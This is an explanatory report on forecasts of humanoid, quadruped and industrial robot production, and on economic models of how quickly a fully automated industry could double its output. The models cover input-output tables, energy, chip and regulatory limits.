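Growth is fast partly because humanoid makers are only now adopting mass production. Agibot, the largest of them, took more than two years to raise its capacity from zero to 5,000 units, then six months to reach 15,000, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). An Agibot executive attributed much of this to new suppliers with experience in large-scale manufacturing, many of them from the car industry.

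Few of these robots go to factories. Counterpoint Research found that over 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research, education or data collection, while 13 per cent were for manufacturing and 5 per cent for warehousing and logistics, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強*. But Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent. The two firms presumably classify robots differently, since a showroom guide robot could count as commercial.

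Conventional industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use at 5 million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. At that rate, the stock doubles about every eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China, but the stock grew by only about 400,000, so roughly 200,000 old ones must have gone out of use. The federation expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 per cent a year. This growth is not explosive, but the figures cover machines that mostly repeat programmed movements.

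### How past demand shocks changed production

Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see how a sudden rise in demand might change these trends. They compared output's annual growth rate before and after the shock. The last column divides the rate after the shock by the rate before it.

| Product | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
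| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

The study treats 1.4 to 2.2 as the range of annual growth multipliers for the most comparable cases. Quadruped production doubles every ten months, which is about 2.3-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold, or doubling times of about seven to five months. For mature products such as arms and drones, the study gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

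Denain and Rivière then suppose that a demand shock arrives at the end of 2027. They expect growth in humanoid production to have slowed by then to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, with output at about 200,000 a year. Output would reach about 9 million a year by the end of 2030 if the shock raised growth to 3.5-fold a year, or about 34 million if it raised growth to 5.5-fold. They round this range to 10 to 30 million.

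The estimate depends heavily on which historical cases are included. If humanoid production accelerated as drone production did, it would reach about 5 million a year. If it accelerated as synthetic rubber production did, it would reach over 300 million. Rubber is a poor guide because the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build even with huge government funding.

It's also unclear whether wartime growth overstates or understates how fast robot production could rise. Governments at war could order car factories to make military vehicles, but investors in robots can't order factories to switch. But a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would spend more to remove each obstacle to producing it.

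### Factories and parts

Denain and Rivière's other method is to examine what manufacturers would need to build. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière expect that, with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting an existing car plant is faster than building a new factory. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

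The study estimates how much factory space humanoids need from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume the plant will achieve 60 per cent of this target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car factory. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends mainly on the comparison with cars. At this density, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so labour for the assembly plants would not seriously limit production.

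Parts are a bigger problem. The world already makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1 per cent of them. Precision reducers are much scarcer. A reducer sits between a motor and a joint and trades speed for turning force, which lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in the study's calculations needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year:

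**3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids**

**2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids**

That ceiling is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but only eight to ten times the 50,000 to 60,000 that analysts expect for 2026. Reaching it would also require every reducer to go into a humanoid. Quadrupeds use planetary reducers too, and the same world supply would be enough for 750,000 of them instead.

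Fewer robots could be built if they were more dexterous. Tesla's latest Optimus humanoid has about 50 powered joints in each hand. If other companies follow this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers, and the supply of reducers would be enough for only about 170,000 robots a year. But many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't require such hands, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has achieved precise work with simple grippers.

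Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers more easily than the supply of chips, because reducers don't require clean rooms or nanometre precision. Current expansion plans would roughly double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million. Production of torque sensors and joint-position encoders would also need to expand, since the current supply of each is enough for about 1.25 million humanoids.

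### Production by the end of 2030

The table gives the study's estimates of annual production rates at the end of 2030, assuming the demand shock arrives at the end of 2027.

| Robot type | Achievable | Plausible if expansion goes well | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
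| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid numbers are lower than those from wartime growth because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of production at full speed. Drone production can rise faster, as it did in Ukraine, where manufacturers started in small workshops and reached over 2 million drones a year.

Market forecasts that don't assume such a shock are lower. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoid shipments in 2030, while Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. If robots became broadly useful two years later than Denain and Rivière suppose, the higher production they project would also come about two years later, although the industry would start from a larger base.

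### From robots to workers

A robot fleet's equivalent in full-time workers is the number of robots in service multiplied by their hours and their output per hour, both relative to a full-time person's. Annual production gives an estimate of the number in service.

If production doubles every year, factories made half as many robots last year as this year, a quarter as many the year before, and so on. All these robots add up to twice this year's output, provided that few have worn out. For production that grows by a factor *f* each year:

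**robots in service ≈ this year's output × *f* ÷ (*f* − 1)**

If production doubles every year, an industry that makes 10 million robots in a year has about 20 million in service. If each robot runs 100 hours a week, which is 2.5 times a full-time person's hours, at 40 per cent of human speed, it does the work of one person (2.5 × 0.4 = 1). Billions of people do physical work, so the equivalent of 20 million more workers would add about 1 per cent or less to the physical workforce.

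Epoch AI's figures for 2030 imply a smaller stock of humanoids, because they are production rates reached at the end of the year. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million a year over three years, factories would have made about 5 to 8 million humanoids in total. The total would be lower if most of the growth came after 2028.

Agibot now promotes a similar measure called Worken. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes it as the number of active robots multiplied by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. Counting only autonomous hours matters because a robot that needs a remote human operator doesn't save the operator's labour, though it may let the operator work somewhere safer.

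### What robots can do unaided

The International Federation of Robotics puts 2025 sales of full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use at about 7,000 (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). It says most humanoids still do specialised jobs and often need human operators. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI. Carmakers were testing at most a few dozen in each plant.

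A bearing factory in China provides one of the few direct comparisons between robots and people. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that Kuavo humanoids there take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The robots therefore work at roughly 40 per cent of human speed, and their success rate is above 98 per cent. About a dozen of them handled 60,000 parts in a year and ran for around 1,000 hours. If that is the total for the group, each robot worked only about 80 hours in the year. That reading fits the number of parts, since 60 an hour is a reasonable pace for one robot but too slow for twelve working at once.

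Figure, an American company, ran one of its humanoids at BMW's plant in South Carolina for eleven months. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, the robot worked for over 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 metal parts, about one every 50 seconds. It averaged 26 hours a week on a single operation, in an area prepared for the robot. BMW hasn't published a human time for comparison. If the robot worked at 40 per cent of human speed, it would have done about a quarter of one worker's work.

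Some recent results are better, though they come from the companies involved. Agibot's G2 robot ran for over 140 hours on a production line, losing less than 4 per cent of the time to stoppages, according to company figures carried by AAP. Figure has reported about 200 hours of parcel sorting by several robots without operators, and the battery maker CATL has fully automated the fitting of one type of connector, with accuracy above 99 per cent, according to Kommersant's *IFR*. Robots can also learn some simple jobs quickly. In a Spanish car-parts factory, a Unitree humanoid learned a task from 12 demonstrations in 11 minutes, then repeated it 200 times in an hour on its own, according to Innovation Post's *Novares testa l'umanoide Unitree in fabbrica*.

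Robots have more trouble with unfamiliar surroundings. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. The tasks included making beds and folding towels, and a trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent. A robot that works at 40 per cent of human speed and completes 56 per cent of its tasks does about 22 per cent as much successful work per hour as a person, and someone has to finish the tasks it fails.

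In car factories, a different part or an unexpected position can make a humanoid slow down or stop. City News Service reports that humanoids are at least eight years away from the more technical stages of car production, such as wiring, welding and painting. Training data is also scarce. A basic general-purpose model typically needs tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, but only about 500,000 usable hours exist.

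In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues that robots are held back by how they are controlled rather than by their hardware. He notes that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. An AI that could do every remote job, he argues, could also operate machines like these. If so, a software update could make millions of existing robots more useful almost at once, without any increase in production. Hardware still sets some limits, and makers of humanoid robots have yet to settle questions about cooling, battery life and safety around people.

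Humanoids do very little of the work that people do today. If 18 per cent of the 22,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026 went into factories and warehouses, about 4,000 are working there. If each does a quarter of one worker's work, together they do the work of about 1,000 people. The 5 million industrial robots do far more, and a fixed arm can finish a loading cycle in 10 seconds, faster than a skilled person. But their output is already part of today's economy, so only additional robots would raise growth.

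### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Binder illustrates how cheap robot labour could become with a $30,000 robot that replaces work costing $30 an hour. The robot must work 1,000 hours to cover its price. Running 168 hours a week, it does the work of 4.2 full-time employees and earns back its price in six weeks. If the employer had only one 40-hour job for it, payback would take 25 weeks.

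His price is lower than most employers would pay for a full-size humanoid now, but it is plausible. Humanoids use similar parts to cars, and Binder expects them to cost tens of thousands of dollars if they are made in the same volumes as cars. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell Optimus for $20,000.

A fuller calculation allows for stoppages, slower work and running costs:

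**payback in weeks = price ÷ [weekly hours × (relative output × hourly wage − hourly running costs)]**

Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above. The running costs are illustrative.

| Change to Binder's example | Saving per week | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,040 | 6 weeks |
| Robot runs 100 hours a week | $3,000 | 10 weeks |
| It works at 40 per cent of human speed | $1,200 | 25 weeks |
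| Maintenance and electricity cost $2 an hour | $1,000 | 30 weeks |
| One $30-an-hour person supervises ten robots | $700 | 43 weeks |
| The robot costs $100,000 | $700 | 143 weeks |

Running costs matter more for slow robots. At full human speed, $5 an hour for maintenance, electricity and supervision would use up a sixth of the saving. At 40 per cent speed, the robot replaces only $12 of labour an hour, so the same costs would use up more than 40 per cent. If each person could supervise only two of these slower robots, supervision alone would cost $15 an hour and the robots would never pay for themselves. They would also never pay for themselves with five robots per supervisor in a country where workers and supervisors cost $10 an hour and the other running costs were still $2 an hour.

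The $100,000 in the last row is close to the lowest current price in a study by the consultancy NEXERY. Centrum.cz reports that the study's prices range from 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, or very roughly $100,000 to $230,000. NEXERY expects the price to fall to about 1.3 million crowns by the end of the decade, and expects the robots to pay for themselves in less than a year in labour-intensive production. So far, no company has publicly shown that a humanoid on a factory line has paid for itself. Binder's six-week figure depends on an AI that can match a person's work hour for hour, and the demand shock in Denain and Rivière's scenario also depends on robots much more capable than those now on sale.

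## How fast could a fully automated industry copy itself?

Binder's $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, but an economy full of these robots couldn't double that quickly. Making more robots takes more steel, making more steel takes more electricity, and building power stations takes concrete and heavy machinery. Binder calculates how fast the whole system could grow by combining input-output analysis, which records what industries buy from each other, with a method for finding an economy's maximum growth rate.

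### What industries need from each other

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. It uses a table of what every industry buys from every other industry. Aluminium smelting, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. In 1945, Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder, he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners later used the method to study how fast American industry could return to war production.

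To calculate growth, economists also need to know how much machinery and how many buildings each industry uses, and how fast they wear out. This equipment is the industry's capital. All of an industry's output then has a use:

**output = inputs used up + capital replaced + capital added + consumption + exports**

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy can sustain. The calculation assumes no consumption or exports, so everything the economy makes goes back into production.

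A hypothetical economy with only one industry shows how this works. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and needs 60 cents of capital, which wears out at 8 per cent a year. Replacing the worn-out capital costs 4.8 cents, which leaves 45.2 cents for new capital. Every 60 cents of new capital adds a dollar of yearly output, so the growth rate is:

**0.5 ÷ 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.75, or 75 per cent a year**

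New capital immediately helps produce more capital, so growth compounds continuously and output doubles in about 11 months. The other growth rates in this section also compound continuously.

When an economy has more than one industry, its growth also depends on their relative sizes. A simple example is an economy that makes only machines and materials, where nothing wears out. Making $1 of machines a year takes 40 cents of materials and 50 cents of installed machines. Making $1 of materials a year takes 20 cents of materials and $1 of installed machines.

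If this economy makes $100 of machines a year, it needs to make $50 of materials: $40 for the machine industry and $10 for the materials industry. Each industry has $50 of installed machines, so the $100 of new machines lets both grow at 100 per cent a year. If the economy made $100 of materials instead of $50, it would have $150 of installed machines, and the same $100 of new machines would let it grow at only 67 per cent a year. Much of the material would also go unused.

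The calculation for a real economy looks for the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same maximum rate. In matrix notation, the balance is:

**x = Ax + Dx + gBx**

Here *x* lists each industry's output and *g* is the growth rate. Table *A* lists the inputs each industry uses up, *D* the capital it must replace each year, and *B* the capital it needs. For tables like these, only one value of *g* allows every industry to have positive output. That value is the maximum growth rate, and the corresponding *x* is the fastest-growing mix of industries.

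### Doubling in about a year

The most recent detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series in which Binder sets out the calculation, uses 398 of them and adds two more, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. The two added industries replace all human labour, while the others keep their 2017 production methods. The calculation counts public roads, water systems and power utilities as capital because private companies depend on them.

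Growth depends heavily on how many hours a week the equipment runs. The table gives doubling times in months for factories that operate as they do now, for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance, and for a theoretical limit with no stops. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Current hours | Day and night | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|
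| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Higher mining and energy costs | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The estimate of about a year is similar to others that assume full automation, including the one in *The Industrial Explosion*. It also doesn't depend much on using American data. With free labour and current operating hours, most of the other advanced economies in the study could double in 12 to 22 months. The study found no reliable tables for China.

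This maximum rate applies to an economy very different from today's. Construction would make up almost 20 per cent of output, up from about 5 per cent now, and machinery would rise from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. Binder expects the change to take several years, during which total output would double only once.

Construction delays slow growth because materials produce nothing while a factory is unfinished. In the one-industry example, suppose new capital takes six months to enter service. By then, the economy has grown by a factor of *e* to the power *g*/2, so it must set aside capital for a larger economy than the one it has now:

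**0.5 = 0.6 × (g + 0.08) × e^(g/2)**

The growth rate falls from 75 to 55 per cent a year, and the doubling time rises from 11 to 15 months.

If a factory takes a year to build, the average delay between installing materials and starting production is only about six months, because builders install some of the materials near the end. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. It also tests delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment. With those delays, an economy running day and night would still double in 18 months if it reinvested everything and mining and energy costs did not rise.

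Consumption has a larger effect. Binder's article gives a doubling time of 20 months if people reinvest half of output. This figure probably leaves out construction delays, because it is about twice the doubling time for a day-and-night economy without such delays. The last row of the table includes both delays and consumption and gives 26 months.

That row uses a standard economic model of how much people save when they care about both present and future consumption:

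**growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) ÷ elasticity**

The discount rate measures how much less people value future consumption than present consumption, and it may be high if they fear a catastrophe. The elasticity measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A discount rate of 10 per cent and an elasticity of 1.5 closely reproduce the table's figures. For example, at a maximum growth rate of 59 per cent, actual growth would be about 33 per cent.

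Competition could make countries save more. If one country reinvests everything and grows at 80 per cent a year, while an equally large rival grows at 40 per cent, the first will have about twice the rival's productive capacity after two years.

### The price of machine workers

Robots and chips, which replace human labour, make up only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix, so halving their costs would barely shorten the doubling time. Much higher costs would have a larger effect. The table shows doubling times in months if robots and chips were free, if they cost what *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes, and if they cost ten times as much.

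| Operating hours | Free | Assumed cost | Ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 14 | 15 | 25 |
| Day and night | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| No stops | 6 | 7 | 12 |

According to Binder's article, even a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect growth. In the table, however, such an increase lengthens the doubling time by about 70 per cent, which is a larger effect than that of construction delays. The economy would still double within about two years.

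A tenfold increase is also quite plausible. The calculation uses the same $30,000 robot, working around the clock at human speed. A $100,000 robot working at 40 per cent of human speed would cost about eight times as much per hour of human labour replaced. This calculation understates the robot's cost because it leaves out failed tasks and human supervision.

For cognitive work, *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a server with eight H100 chips replaces 130 workers, or about 16 per chip. The server and its share of the data centre cost $425,000. The worker estimate uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, and assumes that chips run at peak speed all year. It is close to Epoch AI's median of 15 workers per chip. But chips usually deliver only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, and at that rate each would replace only one to five workers.

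If robots and chips cost more than expected, growth would be slower until their prices fell. But the price of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year, so high computing costs might slow growth for less than a year. There is less evidence on how fast robot prices will fall.

### Energy

Energy supply is a more lasting limit on growth. Oil would run short first. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take an estimated 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels. Expanding it fivefold would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its current size. There is enough coal for even more growth, but burning it would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

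An economy that switched to electricity would grow more slowly, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants require more capital than fossil fuels do. With factories running day and night and no construction delays, the economy would double in 11 months on fossil fuels. At the costs expected in 2030, doubling would take about 17 months on nuclear power or 18 months on solar power with four hours of battery storage. At 2023 costs, solar with the same storage would take 22 months.

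These estimates are for an electricity system built entirely from one technology, which no country would choose. A mix might work better. But four hours of storage can't keep a solar-powered factory running all night, so a reliable solar system would need more batteries and grow more slowly.

Payback times help explain why energy limits growth so much. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment must run to produce as much of the industry's own product as was used to build that equipment, including the amount suppliers used. If a power station takes two years to generate the electricity needed to build another like it, the electricity supply can grow by at most 50 per cent a year.

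Binder calculated payback times for an economy that no longer has offices or other facilities for human workers. With today's mix of fuels, the payback time for electricity generation is about a month, and the whole economy can grow at up to 115 per cent a year. If solar panels provide the electricity, the payback time rises to almost 19 months. This alone limits growth to 64 per cent a year, and the maximum for the whole economy falls to 48 per cent, or a doubling in about 17 months.

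Even if energy were free, the same economy's growth limit would rise only to about 150 per cent a year, because it would still need time to build machine tools and steelworks. Much thinner solar panels, designed to last one year instead of 25, might generate the energy used to make them in as little as ten days, even counting the energy needed for storage and long-distance power lines. But they depend on solar cells that no one makes at scale yet.

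Metals are less of a problem. Copper is the scarcest metal that industry uses in bulk. If the economy grew tenfold, mining companies would have to use poorer ores, and each tonne of copper would require about 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, although motors and transformers would be about 30 per cent larger. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that poorer metal ores would reduce growth by only about 2 percentage points over the first several doublings.

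### Chip factories

Industrial growth might also depend on how fast companies can build factories for leading-edge chips. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that these factories need lithography machines, which print tiny circuit patterns onto silicon. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A new factory must also improve its yield, the share of chips that work. Even a perfect AI analyst would need to run real wafers through thousands of steps to find the causes of defects.

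This problem may not show up in the input-output tables. The capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so chipmakers get the average figure for a larger group of electronics manufacturers. A leading-edge chip factory probably needs far more capital per dollar of output than a plant that assembles electronic equipment.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* partly accounts for chipmaking delays by including the 90 days it takes to process an advanced wafer and extra time to get a new chip factory working. It assumes that AI could cut both delays to about a third of their current length. The paper also argues that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could devote more resources to them early on. It acknowledges that the tables it uses might hide a bottleneck, and its author hasn't studied chipmaking in detail.

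The stock of chips gives this reply some support. Epoch AI's projections of memory shipments imply about 83 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If each replaced 16 workers, they could do the work of about 1.3 billion people, far more than the first few doublings of an automated American industry would require. At 1.6 workers each, the total would be only about 130 million, and a shortage might begin much sooner.

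Once the spare chips were in use, slow chip production would limit the growth rate. Dean forecast that chip production would grow by 25 per cent a year after 2027, which would double output about every three years. If each machine worker kept needing the same number of chips, the automated economy would eventually slow to the same rate.

That pace assumes that people run the chip industry. Better chip designs and more efficient AI models would also reduce the number of wafers needed for each worker, and many robots may be able to use older types of chip that are easier to make. A chip shortage could therefore slow growth for some years, but it would limit growth permanently only if chip factories remained slow to build and there was little progress in getting more work from each chip.

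### Production without people

Using 2017 production methods probably makes the estimate too low. American companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and people had to be present. An automated mine needs no canteen or payroll department, and its trucks need no driver's cab. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that removing facilities and services like these would let the economy double in about nine months, even with construction delays.

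Cheap labour would also change which machines are worth building. The maximum rate at which American industry could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, because companies have replaced workers with machinery. A steel mill from 1947 needs more workers than a modern one but less capital for each tonne of steel. If robots can supply labour at about 8 per cent of today's wages, the older method may allow faster growth.

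Machines could also be less durable. A machine designed to last 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly. In an economy that doubles every year, it would spend most of those years as a tiny part of the system, so a cheaper machine that wears out sooner would be better.

These changes, combined with better management and the option to use production methods from as far back as 1947, give a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling. The estimate assumes that the economy reinvests everything, and the study didn't recalculate how the new methods would affect the supply of raw materials.

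Removing facilities for people is the best supported of these changes. The estimates for less durable capital are much weaker, because they rely on the AI model Claude's judgement of how far engineers could simplify each type of equipment, with no measurements to support it. The estimates of how easily industries could use more labour are based on small changes in wages, so they may not hold when the cost of labour falls by more than 90 per cent.

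### Tasks that stay human

If robots can't do every task, people freed from other jobs could do the rest. In Binder's example, people must still do one task in 20, so production could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers than today. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then.

The tasks that still need people might therefore have little effect on the growth rate at first, then abruptly limit it. They would limit it sooner if they required special skills. Suppose these tasks take 5 per cent of today's labour, but only 20 per cent of workers can learn to do them. Production could then grow only fourfold, or two doublings, before those workers were fully occupied.

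Jones and Tonetti reach a less optimistic conclusion from a model of past economic growth. They treat tasks as links in a chain, so the weakest ones limit total output. In their model, past growth depended on automating new tasks as well as improving machines. When they keep the set of automated tasks fixed, productivity grows far more slowly, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do.

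The two views are compatible if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough, but they differ on what happens if it doesn't. Only the tasks needed for mining, construction and manufacturing matter here. Binder points out that physical production could keep growing even if people still worked as babysitters or singers, because factories don't need either service.

### Dollars and physical goods

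The input-output tables record purchases in dollars, not in tonnes of steel or hours of machine time. Different prices alone wouldn't change the maximum growth rate, because their effects cancel out. If steel cost twice as much, every other industry would appear to need twice as much of it per dollar of output. But each dollar of steel would represent half as much metal, so the steel industry would appear to need half as much of everything else per dollar of output.

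Dollar figures are less reliable when they don't reflect physical production. In Ireland, an extreme case, multinational companies record profits they earned elsewhere, which makes output look very large compared with the country's factories. The same calculation gives Ireland a doubling time of about seven months, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* excludes the country because of this distortion. American figures may be distorted in the same way, though less severely, since some industries earn money from patents and brands that require little physical capital.

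An industry category can also combine very different goods. Construction spending, for example, covers both warehouses and chip factories. Using broader categories doesn't seem to change the American result much. With free labour, a calculation with 45 industries gives a doubling time of about 15 months, compared with 14 months in the detailed version. But both calculations use average capital figures, so comparing them can't rule out a bottleneck in one specialised product.

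### One-off and repeated delays

Slow adoption would delay rapid growth without changing its eventual rate. If companies took two years longer than expected to start using robots, an economy that doubles every year would be a quarter of the size it would otherwise have been at any later date. Binder regards a delay of a few years as minor compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do this work.

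A delay that affects every new factory, such as inspectors keeping each finished building empty for months, would slow every round of growth. If factories ran day and night and equipment delays were about five weeks, lengthening the delay for buildings from six months to two years would raise the doubling time from 13 to 17 months. Permits that companies could obtain before buying any materials would slow growth less, because they wouldn't leave finished capital idle.

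*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes in its faster estimates that AI removes all regulatory delays. Governments may not allow that, and Binder expects regulation to slow the use of robots. He doubts regulation could stop an industrial explosion for long, because a country that allowed automated industry could become far richer than its neighbours within a few years.

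## What comes before full automation, and would growth speed up after it?

Binder's doubling time of about a year applies to an industry that already runs without people and never improves its methods. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, also considers the years before full automation and what might follow it. They expect three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots run factories that build more robots, then very small machines do the building. The stages would overlap because companies would automate physical work gradually.

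Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to start later and move more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI software. They estimate that the computation an AI program needs for the same result halves at least once a year, while robot technology takes one to four years to become twice as efficient.

### People working under AI direction

An AI that can do office work but has no robots can still tell people what to do. It might talk an inexperienced worker through a repair, spot a mistake before it ruins a part, or schedule deliveries so that nobody waits for materials. This requires no new machines, so it could spread quickly if workers and regulators accepted it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, organisations would be three times as productive, and there would be twice as many manual workers:

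**2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10**

The first factor comes from differences between workers. Davidson and Hadshar think that the best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as the average, and that AI could bring most people closer to the best. The comparison only makes sense for people doing similar jobs in the same industry.

David Manheim, a researcher who commented on the essay, objected that this estimate assumes workers' output follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which nobody is many times better than average. If the standard deviation is 20 per cent of the average, the best worker in a thousand produces about 1.6 times the average. Some kinds of output have a fat tail, meaning that a few people produce far more than everyone else. If output is lognormal, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the best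 worker in a thousand produces about 13 times the average. If manual output were distributed this way, the gain from AI direction could be much larger.

Benjamin Todd replied that studies normally find a bell curve, even when they use objective measures of output, and that clearly lognormal results appear only in fairly elite knowledge work. Manheim had already pointed out that most studies measure work in which nobody can get far ahead, such as assembly-line work, where the fastest person can't work faster than the line. Todd agreed that the true spread could be wider, because some people also improve their colleagues' morale. But even a fat tail would raise the estimate only if AI could pass on whatever makes the best workers better, and while it can tell a plumber where a leak probably is, it can't give a welder steadier hands.

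The factor of three for organisations reflects the gap between ordinary firms and the best ones, and other evidence suggests it is too high. Binder reports in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* that a typical American manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from management, research, computing and workers' education, which AI might improve. The rest reflects location, pricing and measurement errors. Closing a third of a 50 per cent gap would raise output by about 17 per cent. The gap in output per worker is wider, especially between rich and poor countries, but much of that gap comes from better equipment, which someone would have to build first.

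The last factor assumes that office workers take manual jobs once AI can do their old ones. That might double the manual workforce in the United States, where a large share of workers do knowledge work. Worldwide, about a billion of roughly 3.5 billion workers do knowledge work. If all of them switched, the manual workforce would grow by only 40 per cent. Many of them might prefer to retire or live on benefits. Subsistence farmers could also move into factories, but tractors would have to replace them in the fields.

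Using 1.17 for organisations and 1.4 for the number of workers lowers the total from 12 to about 3.3. If those workers also had to share today's machines and buildings, and labour had the weight of 0.7 that Erdil and Besiroglu give it, output would rise only about 2.4-fold. Spread over five years, that is still growth of 19 per cent a year, but the increase would happen only once.

Binder also expects people to crowd into factories during the build-out. Investors would bid for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise, and owners would find it worthwhile to reopen idle plants. In his model of this transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Physical output could therefore rise tenfold in six years only if industry used less than half as much electricity per product.

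### Factories that build more factories

The second stage begins when AI-directed machines can do every job needed to make more machines. In an appendix, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the number of machines could grow at first, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. Using more than one approach, they tentatively put the doubling time at about a year, and claim it is closer to a year than to a month or a decade. Binder's calculation also gives about a year. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, though human labour and limited demand held it back. Doubling in about a year would be far outside historical experience. An industry growing at 15 per cent a year, a pace associated with China's boom, takes five years to double.

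Later doublings could be shorter if machines became easier to make. If the same factories could make twice as many machines from the same inputs, the growth rate would double. In many industries, costs fall as more is produced, a pattern called an experience curve. The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 20 per cent each time the world's installed capacity doubled, according to Scientific American's *AI's Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*. At that rate, the price halves after about three doublings of capacity.

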